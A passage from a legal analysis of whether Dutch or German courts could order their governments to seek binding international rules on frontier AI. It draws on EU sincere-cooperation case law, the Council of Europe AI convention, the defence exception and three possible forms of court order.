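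Member states may not get around this by making their own proposals. In 2009, the Court found that Greece had broken EU law by submitting a proposal on ship security to the International Maritime Organization, even though Greece is a member and the Union is not. Greece objected that the Commission had refused to discuss the idea first. The Court answered that even a mistake by the Commission would not entitle a member state to act alone.

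### Sweden's proposal to ban PFOS

Member states must also cooperate with the Union on matters where its competence is not exclusive. Sweden lost a case on this point over PFOS, the chemical whose EU limit featured in the Dutch PFAS case. Sweden wanted the Union to propose adding PFOS to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts dangerous chemicals worldwide and includes both the Union and its member states as parties. On 6 July 2005, a working group of the member states recognised that PFOS had the characteristics of the chemicals the convention covers, but postponed deciding what to propose. Eight days later, Sweden proposed adding PFOS on its own.

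In *Commission v Sweden* (2010), the European Court of Justice held that Sweden had violated its duty of sincere cooperation. This duty applies even when the Union and the member states share competence, as the Court assumed they did here. The Court found a common strategy not to propose a ban on PFOS for the time being, partly because developing countries could have claimed financial aid to comply with one. It inferred this strategy from Council conclusions and the minutes of the working group, although no formal decision had laid it down.

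Sweden compared its proposal to a stricter national environmental rule, which the EU treaties allow. The Court rejected the comparison because a national rule binds only the state that adopts it, while a change to the convention could also bind the Union. The environmental exception that left room for the Urgenda order therefore does not let a member state propose stricter international rules on its own.

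The Netherlands supported Sweden in the case, arguing that a member state should not have to wait indefinitely for the Union when everyone agrees that a substance is dangerous. The Court replied that there was no "decision-making vacuum", since the member states had only postponed their choice. In *The Duty to Remain Silent*, Delgado Casteleiro and Larik criticise this line of case law for turning a duty to make the best possible effort into a strict duty not to act.

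A Dutch court that ordered the government to propose binding rules for frontier models could therefore be ordering it to break EU law. But the government may still speak in favour of an AI treaty, because a speech at the UN, unlike Sweden's proposal, does not start a procedure that could bind the Union. The government would have to be more careful once the Union had its own strategy, because a speech that contradicted that strategy could weaken the Union's negotiating position.

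### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the ECHR, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI, which sets out general principles for protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU signed it on 5 September 2024, and the Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, approved it on 21 April 2026.

*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) states that the convention and the AI Act largely coincide, so the Union has exclusive competence and "only the Union should become a party". As things stand, a Dutch or German court could not order its government to ratify the convention without ignoring that competence. The decision also describes the AI Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation", another term for maximum harmonisation. This further supports the view that the Act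 rules out a Dutch licence.

The member states will keep some influence over how the convention develops. Each may send one representative to the convention's meetings as part of the EU delegation, and the Union will try to obtain 27 votes, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the Union. The ministers want to examine the division of powers separately for each future AI agreement, so their decision does not settle who may conclude a treaty on frontier models.

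### The exception for defence

Member states have more freedom in defence and national security, because both the AI Act and the convention exclude national security and the Act also excludes purely military systems. The Netherlands and Germany could, for example, negotiate a treaty to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Netherlands hosted an international summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023.

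EU law would be less of an obstacle to an order to negotiate a treaty on military AI, although member states must consult each other on foreign policy. The government's discretion would be the greater problem, because choosing whom to negotiate with about weapons is highly political. Such a treaty would also leave out most frontier development. A treaty that limited all large training runs, including those for commercial models, would affect matters the AI Act regulates, even if the governments called it arms control.

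### What diplomacy can change while Washington resists

A Dutch or German commitment cannot bind a developer in California or Hangzhou. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU has failed to persuade President Trump to support a global AI pact. It renewed its efforts after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Von der Leyen considers the new Congress a possible partner for talks on international rules, but expects progress to be slow. Virkkunen said that the EU was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

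The election result may help American legislation more than a treaty, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate can approve them only by a two-thirds majority. Congress can regulate American developers by statute, though Trump could veto the bill.

Urgenda sued the Dutch State in 2013 and won its final judgment in 2019. If claimants brought a suit over AI in 2027, the Dutch Supreme Court would probably decide it after Trump's term ends in January 2029. The State would therefore need a better argument than present American resistance to show that diplomacy is pointless.

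Other governments have also made some progress without the United States. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. Germany has its own seat in the G20, but the Netherlands does not. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask EU leaders to support it in their open letter.

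Sweden's PFOS proposal suggests that a small state can start an international process. In May 2009, less than four years after the proposal and a year before Sweden lost its case in Luxembourg, the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to restrict the chemical worldwide. But Sweden could use a treaty that already had a scientific committee and a voting procedure, and frontier AI has no equivalent.

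### Three possible orders

| Order | What it might require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To negotiate | Open talks with other governments on a treaty that requires independent tests before release | Exclusive external competence |
| To report and justify | Publish within a year an assessment of catastrophic risk, the measures taken since the Call and the reasons why they are sufficient | Finding a legal basis in Germany |
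| To propose action in the Council of the EU | Ask the other member states to request a proposal from the Commission | The government's freedom in negotiations |

An order requiring a government to negotiate has the worst prospects. If it concerned the release of commercial models, it would probably violate EU law. Even a lawful order would be hard to enforce, because a government can attend every meeting without making a serious offer, and a judge can hardly assess whether its concessions were large enough.

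A Dutch court is more likely to order the State to report and justify its policy. Under Urgenda, the State may have to explain why its measures are sufficient, and the Bonaire judgment required it to disclose how much the Netherlands may still emit. In a similar order on AI, the judge would not have to set a target, because the State would have to say how serious it considers the danger and defend its own response. EU law would be little obstacle, since a report on national policy does not regulate AI models. The State could leave out information that would help attackers.

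The report could also make a later lawsuit easier. If the government wrote that independent testing was essential and then did nothing to bring it about, claimants could cite its own words as the standard to judge it by. A vague report would avoid this risk, but it would be weak evidence that the government had examined the danger properly.

In Germany, an order to give reasons is harder to obtain. The court in Neubauer held that Article 20a does not impose a separate duty on parliament to investigate the facts or state reasons when it legislates. Claimants would do better to rely on the government's duty under the CERN decision to obtain an expert assessment.

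An order requiring the government to propose action in the Council of the EU would be compatible with the duty of sincere cooperation, because the government would be working through the Union. Normally, only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but under Article 241 TFEU a simple majority of the Council (14 of the 27 member states) can ask it for a proposal. The Commission must give reasons if it does not make one. Leaders of nine member states signed the Call or the Paris Declaration, so the Netherlands would need at least five more governments even if all nine agreed. The Netherlands could use the same route to ask the Commission to recommend treaty negotiations, which the Council would then have to authorise.

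A court should not dictate how a minister votes or what compromise the minister accepts. It could more easily require the government to raise the subject, especially if the government had signed the Call and then never mentioned mandatory testing in Brussels. By staying silent, the State would also lose an argument that helped it win the PFAS case.
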